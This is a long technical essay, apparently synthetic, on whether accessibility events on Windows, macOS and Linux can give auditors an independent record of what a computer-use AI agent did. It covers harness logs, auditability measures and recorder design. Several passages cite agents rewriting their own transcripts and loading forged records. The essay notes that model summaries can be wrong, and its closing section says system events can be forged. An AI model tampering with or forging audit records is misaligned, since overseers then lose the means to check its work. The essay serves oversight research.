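# Accessibility events as an independent log of what a computer-use agent did on a desktop

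## The question, and the records a desktop agent leaves behind

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical interface by clicking buttons, typing into fields and opening menus. People use these agents to fill in forms, test applications and update records. Afterwards, someone may need to know what an agent did, such as whether it changed a supplier's bank account number or pressed Send before anybody had approved the message. The agent will normally provide a summary, but this is its own account of the actions being checked, and it can be wrong.

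Accessibility events on desktop operating systems are another possible source of records. Applications send out these notifications when their interface changes, such as when keyboard focus moves to a field or a checkbox is ticked. A screen reader turns them into speech or braille so that blind people can use the computer. Another program could save them to disk, and the question is whether the resulting file would let an auditor establish what an AI agent did without relying on the agent's own account. Windows is the natural system to examine because its event system is the best documented.

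### How a computer-use agent works

The model has no connection to the desktop. It takes in text and images and outputs text. A separate program, the harness, passes observations to the model and carries out the actions it requests. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's developer guide to this feature of its Claude models, illustrates the cycle with a simple task, saving a picture of a cat to the desktop. The harness sends the model the task and a list of available tools. Partway through, the model requests a left click at pixel coordinates (512, 742) and then a screenshot. The harness performs the click, captures the screen and returns the results, and the model makes its next request. The cycle ends when a reply contains only text, with no action requests.

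What comes back to the model can be thin. For a click, the guide tells developers, the text "OK" is enough; only screenshots and zoomed views need an image. "OK" means that the harness sent the click. It carries no information about which button lay under the pixel, or whether anything happened. The format that OpenAI uses for its GPT models contains a similar trap. A request to click on a search field and type "penguin" arrives with the status "completed", which means only that the model has finished composing the request. The harness still has to execute it. (An earlier guide, OpenAI's *Computer use*, describes the harness as "the hands on the keyboard and mouse", which is about right.)

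Some agents work from a list of controls instead of a picture. *HobbyLM* (2026), which presents a family of small language models, includes a Windows agent that receives no images. Its harness lists each control's type, name and state on a line of text, and the model picks its target by name and type. The harness cuts the list off at 45 controls because the model can take in only a short text. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) describes a driver that returns the list and a screenshot together, since applications leave some controls out of the list or misdescribe them.

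Other agents write scripts. OpenAI recommends this approach for its GPT-6 Astra model, with the harness running each script through an automation library. A script can contain loops and conditions, so a single request may result in forty clicks, or none if a condition fails.

### The accessibility layer and its events

The list of controls comes from the accessibility layer, the operating-system interfaces through which applications describe their controls to screen readers and similar tools. The *Accessibility Overview* for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, gives the example of a small web page that asks for the visitor's age. A sighted person sees a box containing 42 and two buttons. The accessibility layer presents the page as a tree of objects that includes a text field labeled "Age" with the value 42 and buttons named "Back" and "Next". A screen reader can read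 these objects aloud, and a voice-control program that recognizes the word "Next" can ask the browser to press that button. Password managers and automated tests use the same interfaces. On Windows, the newer version of the layer is UI Automation. Microsoft's *UI Automation Overview* says it provides access to most of what is on the screen, in a tree with the desktop as its root.

An accessibility event is a notification that something in the tree has changed. If the visitor presses Tab and the focus lands on the age field, Chromium fires a focus event, and a screen reader may speak the field's name and value. If the visitor then types, a value-changed event follows. Windows has two event systems. Events in the older one are called WinEvents, and Microsoft lists among their triggers the creation or destruction of an object, a gain or loss of focus, and a change in an object's state, location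 or any other property. A program registers for them with the function SetWinEventHook. The other system, UI Automation, has its own events and its own way of registering for them. In both systems, a program receives only the events it has asked for, and the events are not stored. An event log, meaning a stored, time-ordered recording of accessibility events, therefore exists only if someone started a recorder before the agent began.

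### Six records of one run

An agent told to correct a supplier's bank account number in an accounting program can leave at least six records of its run.

| Record | What it contains | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | The model's own words about what it did | The model |
| Harness log | The actions the model requested and the results it got back, often with screenshots | The harness, which comes from the agent's developer or operator |
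| Screen recording | What the display showed | A capture program, which may be part of the harness |
| Event log | Accessibility events in order of time | A recorder, from notifications that applications and the operating system send |
| System log | Such things as program starts, sign-ins and file access, depending on settings | The operating system |
| Final state | Files, database entries and settings as the run left them | The applications that saved them |

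Ordinary program code, not the model, writes the harness log. When the model outputs a click request, the code stores the request and its result, so a misleading final report from the model does not change those entries. That makes the harness log a useful check on the model. It is a much weaker check on the company that built or operates the agent, because that company's code produced the log and an auditor may be examining that same company. The agent's report and the harness log together form the self-reported trace, because both come from the agent's own software.

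The log may also be less separate from the model than it looks. In an operating system, the audit trail is written by the kernel, the system's privileged core. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) contrasts this with agents whose transcripts are stored in files that the agents' own tools can modify. Of the three command-line agents in the paper, two rewrote their transcripts in what the paper calls bypass mode, and all three loaded a forged record as a user message when they resumed a session. A desktop agent is a different kind of program, but it has the same weakness if its tools can write to the folder that holds its log.

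In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade evidence by the strongest adversary it withstands. An agent's own narrative withstands none and gets a 0. Logs under the provider's control withstand the agent but not the provider, and get a 1. A record gets a 2 if an outside witness holds a fingerprint of it, so later changes can be detected. It gets a 3 if it comes from a protected computing environment that also rules out fabrication when the record is first made. The agent's report in the table gets a 0 and an ordinary harness log gets a 1. An event log's grade depends on who runs the recorder and where the entries go.

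Software developers first turn to the final state of the files. In a practice exercise from OpenAI, software types a note into an editor on a Linux desktop and saves it, and the program then opens the saved file independently and compares the text. In the version where a model chooses the actions, the exercise won't start if the note is already there, since a note left by an earlier run would let the model pass without writing anything. The precaution is sensible because the final state shows the outcome but little about how it came about. An agent that entered a stranger's account number, saved it, and corrected it a minute later could leave the same final entry as one that got it right the first time.

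An investigator can use several records at once. The recorder behind *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) stores video, keyboard and other input events, a log of web activity and copies of the accessibility tree, all aligned in time. It copies the tree when the focus shifts to another window, or when the tree has changed and 15 seconds have passed, so it produces a series of snapshots rather than an event log. *EnvOS* (2026) reconstructs agents' test runs entirely from raw material such as snapshots, access logs, lists of steps and screen frames, ignoring any stored verdict on whether the run succeeded. For one set of 48 runs, the reconstructed outcomes all matched the stored ones. This is encouraging, but the researchers built the test environment and could decide in advance what it would record, whereas a program on an ordinary PC, such as accounting software, keeps only the records its maker thought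 to include.

### What an auditor needs from a record

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. They argue that an auditor needs five things from the record to reach a defensible verdict, and they call these the dimensions of auditability.

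- *Action recoverability*: the record shows what happened. A log entry stating that the agent queried a database, without the query or the answer, proves that there was an action but does not allow anyone to reconstruct it.
- *Lifecycle coverage*: the record shows the context, including retries, approvals and handovers. Perhaps a policy check blocked a first version of the email, and the agent reworded it and obtained approval on the second try. With only the query and the final email to go on, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from one that worked its way around the check.
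- *Policy checkability*: the record contains the fields that a rule refers to. If the rule requires prior approval and no entry has a field for approvals, the answer is neither "complied" nor "violated" but "undecidable", however many thousand events the log holds.
- *Responsibility attribution*: the record connects the action to whoever caused it, along a chain that may run from a user through an agent and its tools to an outside service.
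- *Evidence integrity*: the auditor has grounds to believe that nobody has altered the record.

The paper defines two measures of action recoverability, the action coverage rate (or coverage) and record fidelity. Both are simple enough to work out by hand.

coverage = relevant actions with at least one field in the record ÷ all relevant actions

fidelity = the average, over the covered actions, of (needed fields in the record ÷ needed fields)

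Suppose the agent in the accounting program performs five relevant actions: it opens the supplier's entry, replaces the account number, ticks a box marked "verified", saves the entry, and deletes a warning message from the inbox. To reconstruct each action, the auditor needs four fields: the application, the control, the new value or state, and the time. The log contains all four for opening the entry and replacing the account number, only the application and the time for the tick and the save, and nothing for the deletion. Coverage is then 4/5, or 0.8, and fidelity is (4/4 + 4/4 + 2/4 + 2/4) ÷ 4, or 0.75. The log holds only 12 of the 20 fields the auditor needs, even though both figures look respectable. The missing deletion, arguably the most interesting thing the agent did, does not lower fidelity, because fidelity averages over covered actions only.

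Calculating coverage requires knowing that there were five actions, but that number can't be determined from the log alone, because a missing entry leaves no visible gap. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), a follow-up by several of the same authors, therefore requires an auditor to test coverage against a record the agent does not write. In its teaching example, a firm states that a person approves every external email. The agent's log contains a confirmation, under a user's account, for one email to a press address, and the mail gateway's log records the delivery. But the authorization server, which issues the approvals that count under the firm's policy, has no approval for that email. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false.

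Zhao and colleagues judge such claims supported, contradicted or undecidable. Contradicting a claim is easier than supporting it. One authenticated exception contradicts the claim, even if half the other records are missing, whereas support requires evidence that the records captured every email and that each one conformed. An incomplete event log could therefore still be used to show that an agent made a false statement about something it did, but not that the agent did nothing else.

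For integrity, Nian and colleagues use a scale with four levels.

- Level 0, none: someone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1, append-only: the storage does not allow anyone to delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds the individual entries.
- Level 2, hash-chained: hashes, short fingerprints computed from the content, link the entries, so that a change to one entry breaks the links after it.
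- Level 3, signed: digital signatures allow an outsider to verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

Hash chains and signatures make a record tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. But a signature added on Friday cannot prove that nobody edited the file on Wednesday, as the authors warn. An intact record may also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a program that downloads a web page, stops at its size limit and computes a fingerprint of what it has. The fingerprint is correct and anyone can sign it, but it covers only the first part of the page.

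*Auditable Agents* is a position paper. It acknowledges that its framework has not been used for a complete audit of any deployed system, that its supporting experiments use the authors' own tools, and that it cannot say what coverage rate is good enough. The framework is also meant for agents that call tools and databases, where a request has a name and arguments. On a desktop, the request may be only a click at a pixel. A harness log can record that click perfectly, but the auditor still has to work out from screenshots what it did. Accessibility events look attractive here because they refer to controls and values rather than pixels.

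### The case for the event log, in five premises

The argument that an event log could show what an agent did, independently of the self-reported trace, needs all of the following.

1. The agent does not write the events. The operating system and the applications generate them, as Microsoft describes for WinEvents.
2. The agent's actions cause events.
3. An auditor can read the actions back from the events.
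4. The auditor can tie those actions to the agent, and not to a person at the keyboard or to some other program.
5. The record reaches the auditor unaltered.

When the agent clicks on the account-number field in the accounting program, the program would send a focus event. When the agent types, the program would send a value-changed event, which lets a recorder look up the new number. An auditor would infer from this sequence that someone replaced the account number, then establish that the agent did it and that nobody has edited the file since.

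Most of the premises correspond to parts of the framework of Nian and colleagues. Coverage corresponds to the premise that actions cause events, fidelity to the premise that an auditor can read the actions back, attribution to the premise that the actions can be tied to the agent, and integrity to the premise that the record is unaltered. Lifecycle coverage and policy checkability have no separate premises because they depend on whether steps such as approvals and retries leave events with the necessary fields.

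The premise about who writes the events is the only one that none of the five dimensions covers. An operator could sign a fabricated log at the moment of writing and still reach Level 3, so Zhao and colleagues insist that a claim name the writer of each record before anyone opens the record. Without an independent writer, even a complete and well-protected event log would be one more statement from the agent's side.

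How widely the premises must hold depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor who wants to establish that the agent changed one account number needs them to hold for one text field in one program, but to establish that the agent touched nothing else, the auditor would need them to hold for everything on the computer that the agent could reach.

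## How an accessibility event is raised, delivered and logged

When the agent replaces the supplier's account number in the accounting program, the resulting WinEvent identifies the field and the kind of change but does not contain the new number. The recorder has to query the accounting program for the number afterwards, and by then the field may hold a different value.

### From the text field to the recorder

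Microsoft describes the exchange between an application and a listener in six steps. With registration put first and the accounting program filled in, it goes like this:

1. Before the agent starts, the recorder calls SetWinEventHook. It specifies which events it wants and supplies a callback, a function of its own that Windows will run for each matching event.
2. The agent changes the number, and the accounting program calls a Windows function named NotifyWinEvent. (For many standard controls, Windows raises the event itself.)
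3. Windows looks for listeners that have registered for this type of event. If there are none, nothing further happens.
4. Windows runs the recorder's callback and passes it a short description of the event.
5. The callback calls another function, AccessibleObjectFromEvent, to get access to the text field. This sends a message to the accounting program, which returns either a reference to the field's accessibility object or a zero. After a zero, Windows creates a substitute object.
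6. Through that object, the callback reads the field's name, value and other properties.

NotifyWinEvent takes four arguments: the event type, the window, the object within the window and, if there is one, the child element. Microsoft requires applications to call it after the change, so a WinEvent from an application concerns something that has already happened. Windows itself raises a few events before the change, such as the one for a window about to be minimized.

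The log can contain only events that the recorder registered to receive. The example program in Microsoft's *SetWinEventHook function (winuser.h)* registers for events 4 to 5, the opening and closing of a menu, and prints the menu's name. It would print nothing if an agent changed an account number without using a menu. A recorder can instead request every event type from every process on the current desktop. Microsoft advises developers to register only for the events they need, because unnecessary callbacks take time. This advice suits a screen reader, whose developers know what it will speak, better than it suits an audit, because the auditor may not know until weeks later which events mattered.

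Every combination of options that Microsoft lists as valid excludes events from the recorder's own process, or at least from the thread (a strand of execution within a process) that registered for events. If an operator builds the recorder into the harness, the event log may never include an approval window that the harness displays.

### The seven parameters

The callback receives seven parameters. Microsoft's *WINEVENTPROC callback function (winuser.h)* leaves the entry for the thread blank, but an older version of the page, *WinEventProc Callback Function*, defines it.

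| Parameter | What it contains | What an auditor can get from it |
|---|---|---|
| hWinEventHook | The registration that led to this call | Nothing about the action; it only separates several registrations by one recorder |
| event | A number for the event type | The kind of change |
| hwnd | The handle, or reference number, of the window, if the event has one | The window, and through it the application |
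| idObject | The object within the window | Whether the event concerns, say, a menu or a scroll bar |
| idChild | The child element, or a marker for the object itself | Which item in a list or toolbar |
| idEventThread | The thread that generated the event or that owns the window | A second route to the process involved |
| dwmsEventTime | The time of the event in milliseconds | Its place in time, but without a date |

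A "window" here can be as small as one text field, since many Windows programs give each control its own window. The time is a 32-bit count of milliseconds, which starts over after 49.7 days, so the recorder has to add the date from its own clock.

None of the seven parameters contains text. If the recorder stored only what Windows passed to it, the log would show that the value of an object in a particular window changed at a particular time, but it would not include the name "Account number" or the number itself.

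### The gap between the event and the lookup

Suppose a script that the agent wrote sets the field to an account number ending in 7731 and, 40 milliseconds later, to the correct one ending in 7713. The recorder is busy and reaches the first event after 60 milliseconds. It looks up the field's value and gets 7713, then does the same for the second event. The log now contains two value changes, both showing 7713, and the only hint of the wrong number is a line that looks like a duplicate. If the script had waited a minute before correcting the number, the recorder would have had time to read 7731.

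The control can also disappear before the lookup. Microsoft's *In-Context Hook Function Precautions* says that a listener should first check that the window still exists. For example, if a dialog box closes when its Save button is clicked, the button may no longer exist when the recorder requests its name. If the lookup fails, the event supplies at most the application and the time, two of the four fields in the earlier fidelity example.

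According to Microsoft's *AccessibleObjectFromEvent function (oleacc.h)*, the function does not work for an object that an application has just created, because the object is not fully initialized, and listeners should not call it for a destroyed object. Microsoft recommends watching for the events that show or hide an object instead. If the control that raised the event has no accessibility object of its own, the function can return the control's parent. The function also returns a child ID, which the recorder needs to ask the parent about the right element.

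### A published listing

The developer Pavel Yosifovich wrote a small recorder and published its output in Scorpio Software's *Windows Hook Events*. The program registers for all events from all processes and prints each event's parameters, the process that owns the window and the name of the object. The first listing has 21 lines, with gaps where Yosifovich shortened it.

Eleven of the 21 lines have "(null)" in place of a name. Another seven are for the mouse pointer, whose name is listed as its current shape, such as "Normal" or "Vertical size". Of the remaining three, one is for the desktop and two are for the terminal window in which the recorder was running.

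Four of the missing names belong to objects that Windows Task Manager had just created or destroyed, and Microsoft's documentation gives no reason to expect a name in those cases. The other seven are harder to explain, but the program may be part of the cause. It requests the name using the child ID from the event, whereas Microsoft's example uses the child ID returned by the lookup. If the two IDs differ, the request can fail even though the control has a name. The listing is therefore better evidence of how easily a recorder loses names than of how often applications omit them.

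For the second listing, Yosifovich loaded the callback into Notepad. The first 18 of the listing's 22 lines are pointer events from a span of 125 milliseconds. They do not include the pointer's coordinates, which would take another lookup. The twentieth line is the one an auditor would want, a foreground event for "Untitled - Notepad". A recorder should probably use the object ID to drop pointer events, which otherwise fill most of the file whenever the mouse moves.

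Code 0x800B appears as "Location Changed" in one listing and as "Name Change" in the other. These labels come from a helper function in the program, so a log should store the numeric code. The times advance in steps of about 15 milliseconds, and events often share one. In the Notepad listing, a pointer movement, the start of a mouse capture and the foreground event all have the time 70717843. Their order is known only because the program printed them in sequence, so a log should also record the order of events.

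The remaining problem is that an event's window and thread can belong to different processes. In the first listing, thread 72172 appears with both the desktop window, which belongs to process 1756, and the terminal window, which belongs to process 67928. A thread belongs to only one process, so at least one of these numbers identifies the window's owner and not the thread's process. A recorder that stores only one of the two processes discards information that an auditor may need for attribution.

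### Events that report an act, and events that report a change

Microsoft's *Event Constants (Winuser.h)* contains several dozen event types. Six of them matter most for following an agent's work.

| Event | When it occurs | Act or change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground | A different window comes to the front | Change; the agent may have switched windows, or a program may have opened one |
| Focus | An object receives the keyboard focus | Change; a click, the Tab key or the application itself can move the focus |
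| Value change | The value of a control changes, as in a text field or slider | Change; a progress bar raises it with nobody touching anything |
| State change | A control becomes checked, pressed, enabled or the like | Change, though a button also raises it when someone clicks or releases it |
| Selection | One item in a list, tree or row of tabs becomes the selected one | Change |
| Invoked | Something activates an object, for instance by clicking a button | Act |

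Only the invoked event directly reports an action. A state-change event would show that the box marked "verified" became ticked, but the accounting program could have ticked it automatically once the account number passed a check. Inferring the agent's actions from such changes requires combining several events and knowing something about the application.

A few less common events also report acts: pressing Alt+Tab, releasing it, starting to drag an element, and dropping it. Microsoft's definitions of these events refer to "the user", but that wording does not establish that a person was at the keyboard. Events for opening and closing dialog boxes would be useful to an auditor, since so many approvals and warnings appear there. However, Microsoft notes that Windows does not send these events, or those for pop-up menus, consistently, so an auditor can't conclude from a missing dialog event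 that no dialog box appeared.

One event can also stand for many changes. When an agent selects 200 emails, the mail program may send a single event meaning that the selection has changed substantially, instead of one event per email. The listener then has to query the list to find out which emails are selected, and if the agent deletes them immediately, the query may come too late to identify them. Similarly, an application that hides a whole panel sends an event for the panel but none for the fields inside it.

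### Where the callback runs

A recorder can run its callback in its own process ("out of context" in Microsoft's terms) or inside the application that raises the events ("in context"). The choice affects how far the values in the log can be trusted.

With an out-of-context hook, Windows copies the event's parameters from one process to the other and puts the event in a queue. The accounting program keeps running while the event waits, which is why the recorder in the earlier example missed the number ending in 7731. Delivery is noticeably slower than in context, but Microsoft guarantees in *Out-of-Context Hook Functions* that the callback receives all events in the order they occurred.

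An in-context callback sits in a code library that Windows loads into the accounting program. Microsoft describes these callbacks as very fast, since nothing has to cross from one process to another. NotifyWinEvent does not return until the callback has finished, so the part of the program that raised the event waits while the recorder reads the field. The logged value is therefore much more likely to be the one that caused the event. But a slow recorder slows down the accounting program, and a request to an object that no longer exists can crash the program unless its developers have guarded against this. An operator may not want to use in-context callbacks on the company's accounts because of that risk.

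A recorder can't rely on in-context delivery everywhere either. Even if it requests this method, events from console windows and events that pass between 32-bit and 64-bit programs arrive out of context. If the recorder covers the whole desktop, events from Windows Store apps also arrive out of context, unless an accessibility tool with special privileges installed the callback.

If an out-of-context recorder can't keep up, events accumulate. Windows allocates memory for each event and frees it when the callback returns. Microsoft warns that the buildup eventually leads to a fault or extremely slow response times, and lists rapid events, a slow system and a slow callback among the causes. It doesn't mention skipping events to catch up. Based on that description, overload would make the computer slower and slower until something failed, and the log might end there instead of missing events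 throughout.

A callback can keep the queue short by storing the seven parameters, returning at once and leaving the lookups to another thread. Each lookup then happens later, when the field is more likely to have changed. A developer has to choose between this risk and a longer queue, and for an audit the right choice may depend on the event type. After a focus event, the lookup can wait a little because a field's name rarely changes, but a value has to be read at once because it could soon change again.

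The promise about order has a catch as well. It covers the order in which events reach the callback, and the callback can be interrupted before it has finished with one. Microsoft's *Guarding Against Reentrancy in Hook Functions* uses the case of a text field that changes twice:

1. The first value-change event arrives, and the callback asks for the field's accessibility object.
2. While it waits for the reply, Windows delivers the second event and starts the callback again.
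3. The second call looks up the value, writes its line and ends.
4. The first call resumes and writes its line below the other one.

Microsoft calls this reentrancy and says developers can detect and handle it but cannot prevent it, because the lookup itself allows the next event to arrive. As a simple precaution, a logger can give each event a sequence number as soon as the callback starts, before any lookup. The lines may still be out of order in the file, but an auditor can sort them by number.

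### Events in UI Automation

UI Automation, the newer Windows system, removes one of these difficulties by sending the new value with the event. When a property changes, the listener's callback receives the element, the property and the new value, so a log of the two quick changes to the account number could contain both 7731 and 7713. A listener subscribes separately to focus changes, property changes, changes in the structure of the tree and other kinds of event. It can also limit a subscription to part of the tree, such as one dialog box.

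Microsoft's *UiaRaiseAutomationPropertyChangedEvent function (uiautomationcoreapi.h)* specifies that an application has to supply both the old and the new value when it raises a property-change event in UI Automation, but the callback receives only the new one. The callback also has no parameter for the time, unlike a WinEvent, which has a time but no value, so the recorder has to note when the property-change event arrived.

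UI Automation can raise an event when nothing has changed. Microsoft's *UI Automation Events Overview* gives the example of a user who tabs to a text field and then clicks a button to update it, which raises a text-changed event even if the user did not edit the text. Selection events and some property-change events can also occur without a change. An auditor should therefore compare each value with the previous one before concluding that anything changed. Changes can also go unreported because, according to Microsoft's *Subscribing to UI Automation Events*, applications do not raise every event they could.

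Actions have their own category here, element actions, but it covers both a click on a button and a command from another program to invoke it, and an agent can do either. Microsoft's *Event Identifiers* also lists an event for specified input that was discarded or otherwise reached no element. This event would interest an auditor who wants to know about failed attempts.

### macOS and Linux

On macOS, a listener creates an observer to receive notifications. An observer receives them "from the specified application", according to Apple documentation quoted by Hofman (2009) on an Apple mailing list. A recorder for the whole desktop would thus need one observer for each application and would have to create another whenever the agent started a new program. The listener also registers each notification for a particular element and gets an error if that isn't possible, according to the documentation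 for Hammerspoon, a tool for automating Macs. Developers who build their own controls have to post the notifications themselves, and Apple's *Implementing Accessibility for Custom Controls* uses a changed value as its example.

Linux desktops use a system called AT-SPI, whose events can contain much more. *AtspiEvent*, from the documentation for GTK, a widely used set of interface components, lists six fields: the type, the source, two numeric details, a field for any other data and the sender. A table from the Linux Foundation shows what they contain in one implementation. An event for inserted text contains the text and its start and end positions, and an event for deleted text contains the deleted text. If an agent replaced the supplier's account number on such a system, the log could show both the old number and the new one without a lookup. State-change events also include whether the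 state is now on or off, and mouse-button events include the coordinates of the click.

AT-SPI would be the best of these systems for an auditor if every application followed that table, but the Linux Foundation notes that other implementations may include different information and that nobody enforces a standard. The six fields also don't include a time, so the recorder again has to add one.

### What to store

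All these streams are live, so a recorder must already be running when the agent starts. In UI Automation, an application does not have to raise an event that no listener has subscribed to.

Microsoft's own tools for developers to test whether an application raises the right events also record only on request. In Accessibility Insights, the current one, the table of events stays empty until the tester chooses event types and starts recording. The older AccEvent, described in Microsoft's *Accessibility tools*, can write events to a text file from when the tester selects "Start Logging to File" until the tester stops it. For WinEvents, it reports each object's name, role and state by default, but not its value. With those settings, the file could show that the account-number field had changed but not what it changed to.

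A recorder built for auditing would need to store more. The following table uses the account-number change as an example, with invented figures.

| Field | Where the recorder gets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | Its own counter, as the callback starts | 20418 |
| Event time | The event | 78493000 |
| Date and time of arrival | Its own clock | 4 December 2026, 14:07:31.482 |
| Event type as a number | The event | 0x800E (value change) |
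| Window, object and child IDs | The event | Three numbers |
| Thread, its process and the owner of the window | The event and further lookups | accounts.exe for both processes |
| Name and role of the control | Lookup | "Account number", text field |
| Value and state | Lookup, or the event itself in UI Automation | Number ending in 7713, editable |
| Time and result of the lookup | Its own clock and the reply | 12 milliseconds after arrival, successful |

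An auditor needs the last row to judge whether the value belongs to the event. A value looked up 12 milliseconds after the event is more likely to belong to it than one looked up two seconds after. The log should record a failed lookup as a failure, because an empty space could also mean that the field was blank.

For each recording, the file also needs to include when the recorder started and stopped, which event types and processes it registered for, and whether its callback ran in or out of context. Otherwise, an hour without entries could mean either that the agent was idle or that the recorder had crashed.

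## Who writes the events, and what independence requires

The case for an event log assumes that the agent does not write the events. This is true of an agent that only clicks and types. An accounting program, for example, sends a value-changed event because a field changed, regardless of what the model later writes in its report. Microsoft's *What Are WinEvents?* lists both Windows and applications as senders, and for many controls the application is the only sender.

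### What Windows raises and what it leaves to applications

The Windows component USER creates, moves, resizes and destroys standard controls. Sinclair (2000), in *Microsoft Active Accessibility*, calls it the "natural candidate" to raise their events as well. Microsoft assigns Windows the events for system-wide focus changes, changes of the active window, and objects that Windows itself provides, such as common controls. According to Microsoft's *Generating Appropriate WinEvents*, applications have to raise the rest, meaning events for custom controls, windowless elements (which an application draws inside a window without giving them one of their own) and anything else that USER does not cover.

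The same event type can come from the operating system or the application, depending on the control. The following table is based on Microsoft's list of event constants.

| Event | Windows raises it for | The application has to raise it for |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground | Every change of the foreground window | Nothing; applications "never send this event" |
| Focus | Windows, menus, and list, tab and tree controls | Its own accessible objects |
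| Value change | Text boxes, sliders, scroll bars, progress bars and a few others | Its own accessible objects |
| State change | Check boxes, buttons, combo boxes and several others | Its own accessible objects, where it has described them |
| Selection | List, tab and tree controls | Its own accessible objects |
| Start and end of drag-and-drop mode | Nothing | Every application that supports dragging and dropping |

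Microsoft reserves some events for Windows, including those for foreground changes, Alt+Tab, and minimizing or moving a window. This is a rule for developers, though, and an event's type does not prove that the sender followed it. Microsoft also tells applications not to send the system alert event, yet an older version of Chromium's Windows code sends it for alerts on web pages. That is harmless, and presumably useful to people with screen readers, but it means an auditor cannot assume that every "system" event came from the system.

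### A text box, a grid and a web page

Suppose first that the account-number field is a standard Windows text box. Windows raises the value-change event and, when the recorder looks up the field, supplies the description through a substitute object. Sinclair explains that Windows uses the class name of the control's window to decide how to fill in this description. It returns the window's text as the name of a button, but as the value of a text box. A text box gets its name from its label, such as "File name:" in the standard dialog for opening a file. The application has little control over any of this, so the entry "Account number, ending in 7713" is about as independent of the accounting program as an accessibility event can be.

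The developer did write the label and the code that saves the number. The event shows what the box contained, but the program could still save something else. Passwords are an exception, because Microsoft's *Edit Control* specifies that a request for the value of a password field returns an "access denied" error. If an agent changes a password, the log can show that the field changed but not what the agent typed.

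Even when Windows raises the event for a standard text box, the code that does so is within the application's reach, because the Windows libraries that contain standard controls run inside the application's own process. Wine, an open-source reimplementation of Windows, has a similar arrangement. Povirk's patch *comctl32* makes Wine's text box call NotifyWinEvent, the same function that applications call for their custom controls, after its text changes.

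Now suppose the program shows its suppliers in a grid it draws itself, with 400 cells in a single window. Microsoft's *Custom User Interface Elements* includes such controls among those that developers themselves have to describe. If the developer hasn't done this, Windows creates a generic object and raises events for the window that contains the grid. The object contains at most a position, a parent, a name taken from the window's text, and any child windows. The log could show that the agent moved into the grid, but not which supplier it edited.

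If the developer has made a custom control accessible, the log entries are much richer. Microsoft's *Using Active Accessibility to Expose Custom Controls* requires the application to create objects that represent the controls, to call NotifyWinEvent when they gain focus or change state, and to answer requests for their properties. The log might then contain "Bank account, row 14, ending in 7713", but the accounting program wrote every part of that line. Sinclair presents "complete control over the information exposed" as the benefit to developers. For an auditor, that control is a drawback because Windows has no second description of the cell to compare with the program's.

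Many controls fall between these two. A developer can modify a standard text box, and the events from Windows usually still work. If the changes are large, the developer has to treat the result as a custom control. Microsoft advises developers to check by comparing the modified control with the original in its inspection tools. Before relying on a log, an auditor can run a similar check by changing one supplier by hand in a test copy of the program and seeing which events arrive and what they contain.

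An auditor can't assume that developers have described the elements of their interfaces. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examines datasets of recorded interfaces used to train computer-use agents. In the newer dataset, it found no description for about 43% of the elements that needed one, and for 73% of input controls (69% if hint text, the gray prompt inside an empty field, counts as a name). These figures are for missing descriptions, not missing events, and a screen reader can sometimes use a nearby label instead. But an auditor can learn little from an event if the field it came from has no name.

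The third case is a supplier form on a web page, which has more than one author. Chromium's *How Chrome Accessibility Works, Part 3* describes how the browser arrives at its events:

1. The page changes, and the browser's rendering engine marks the affected part of the accessibility tree as out of date.
2. The browser collects the changes into a single update to the tree.
3. A component named AXEventGenerator compares the old and new data for each changed element, decides which events to fire and removes duplicates.
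4. The browser sends those events in the form that the operating system uses.

The website therefore does not choose the events. The browser infers most of them from changes in the tree. Autocorrection is one of the few exceptions, because in the tree it looks like any other edit. The browser also has to work out which window has the focus, since two windows can report a focus change at nearly the same time and in either order. Chromium does this before it fires any events.

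The browser's developers also adapt the events to the programs that usually receive them. According to a comment in the older Windows code, the browser sends one redundant event because JAWS, a commercial screen reader, fails to process the other event in one of its modes in the 2018 and earlier versions. An auditor could easily count the two events as two changes.

The website supplies the names and values, and they don't have to come from the text on the screen. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), whose software reads the accessibility tree on Linux, found that Booking.com hides the visible price from screen readers and gives them a separate copy in a collapsed element beside it. Amazon does the same. The two prices presumably almost always match, but a log would contain the screen-reader copy rather than the price a person sees.

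### Independent of whom?

An event log can be independent of the model but still depend on the company that runs it. Four kinds of independence matter, and by default the log fully has only the first.

| Independent of | By default? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's words | Yes | Events come from changes in the interface, not from the model's text |
| The harness | In part | Windows and applications raise the events, but the harness may run the recorder and store the file |
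| The application being operated | In part | For custom controls, the application supplies both the event and the description |
| The user account in which the agent runs | No | A recorder normally runs on the same desktop as the agent, with the same rights |

The first kind is enough for an auditor who only suspects that the model's summary is wrong. However, the log also records whatever the agent types into a field as a value. If the agent enters "Approved by finance" as a comment, the log is good evidence that the comment contained those words, but no evidence that anyone in finance approved anything.

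Dependence on the application is often tolerable. The company that makes the accounting program probably has no stake in a dispute about somebody else's agent, so the auditor mainly has to worry about mistakes in the program. This no longer holds if one company makes both the agent and the application, as when a browser maker's agent operates its own browser, or if the agent wrote the application.

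Independence from the harness is valuable even when everyone is honest. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for building and running agents, looking for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. None kept one. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote it itself, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind.

They also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, these rejections and others for an invalid argument left gaps in 19 records. The records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had a second record from outside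 the harness.

These were programming agents, and the second record consisted of model traffic, processes and file changes, not accessibility events. Still, an accessibility event log could serve a similar purpose on a desktop, as long as the harness does not also run the recorder.

### No proof of origin

The most serious weakness arises when an agent can run its own code. MITRE's catalogue of common software weaknesses covers misplaced trust in system events in *CWE-360*, which warns that events often have no authentication, so the recipient cannot verify where they came from. On Windows, any application can send a message to any window on the same desktop. *CWE-360* tells developers, "Never trust or rely on any of the information in an Event for security."

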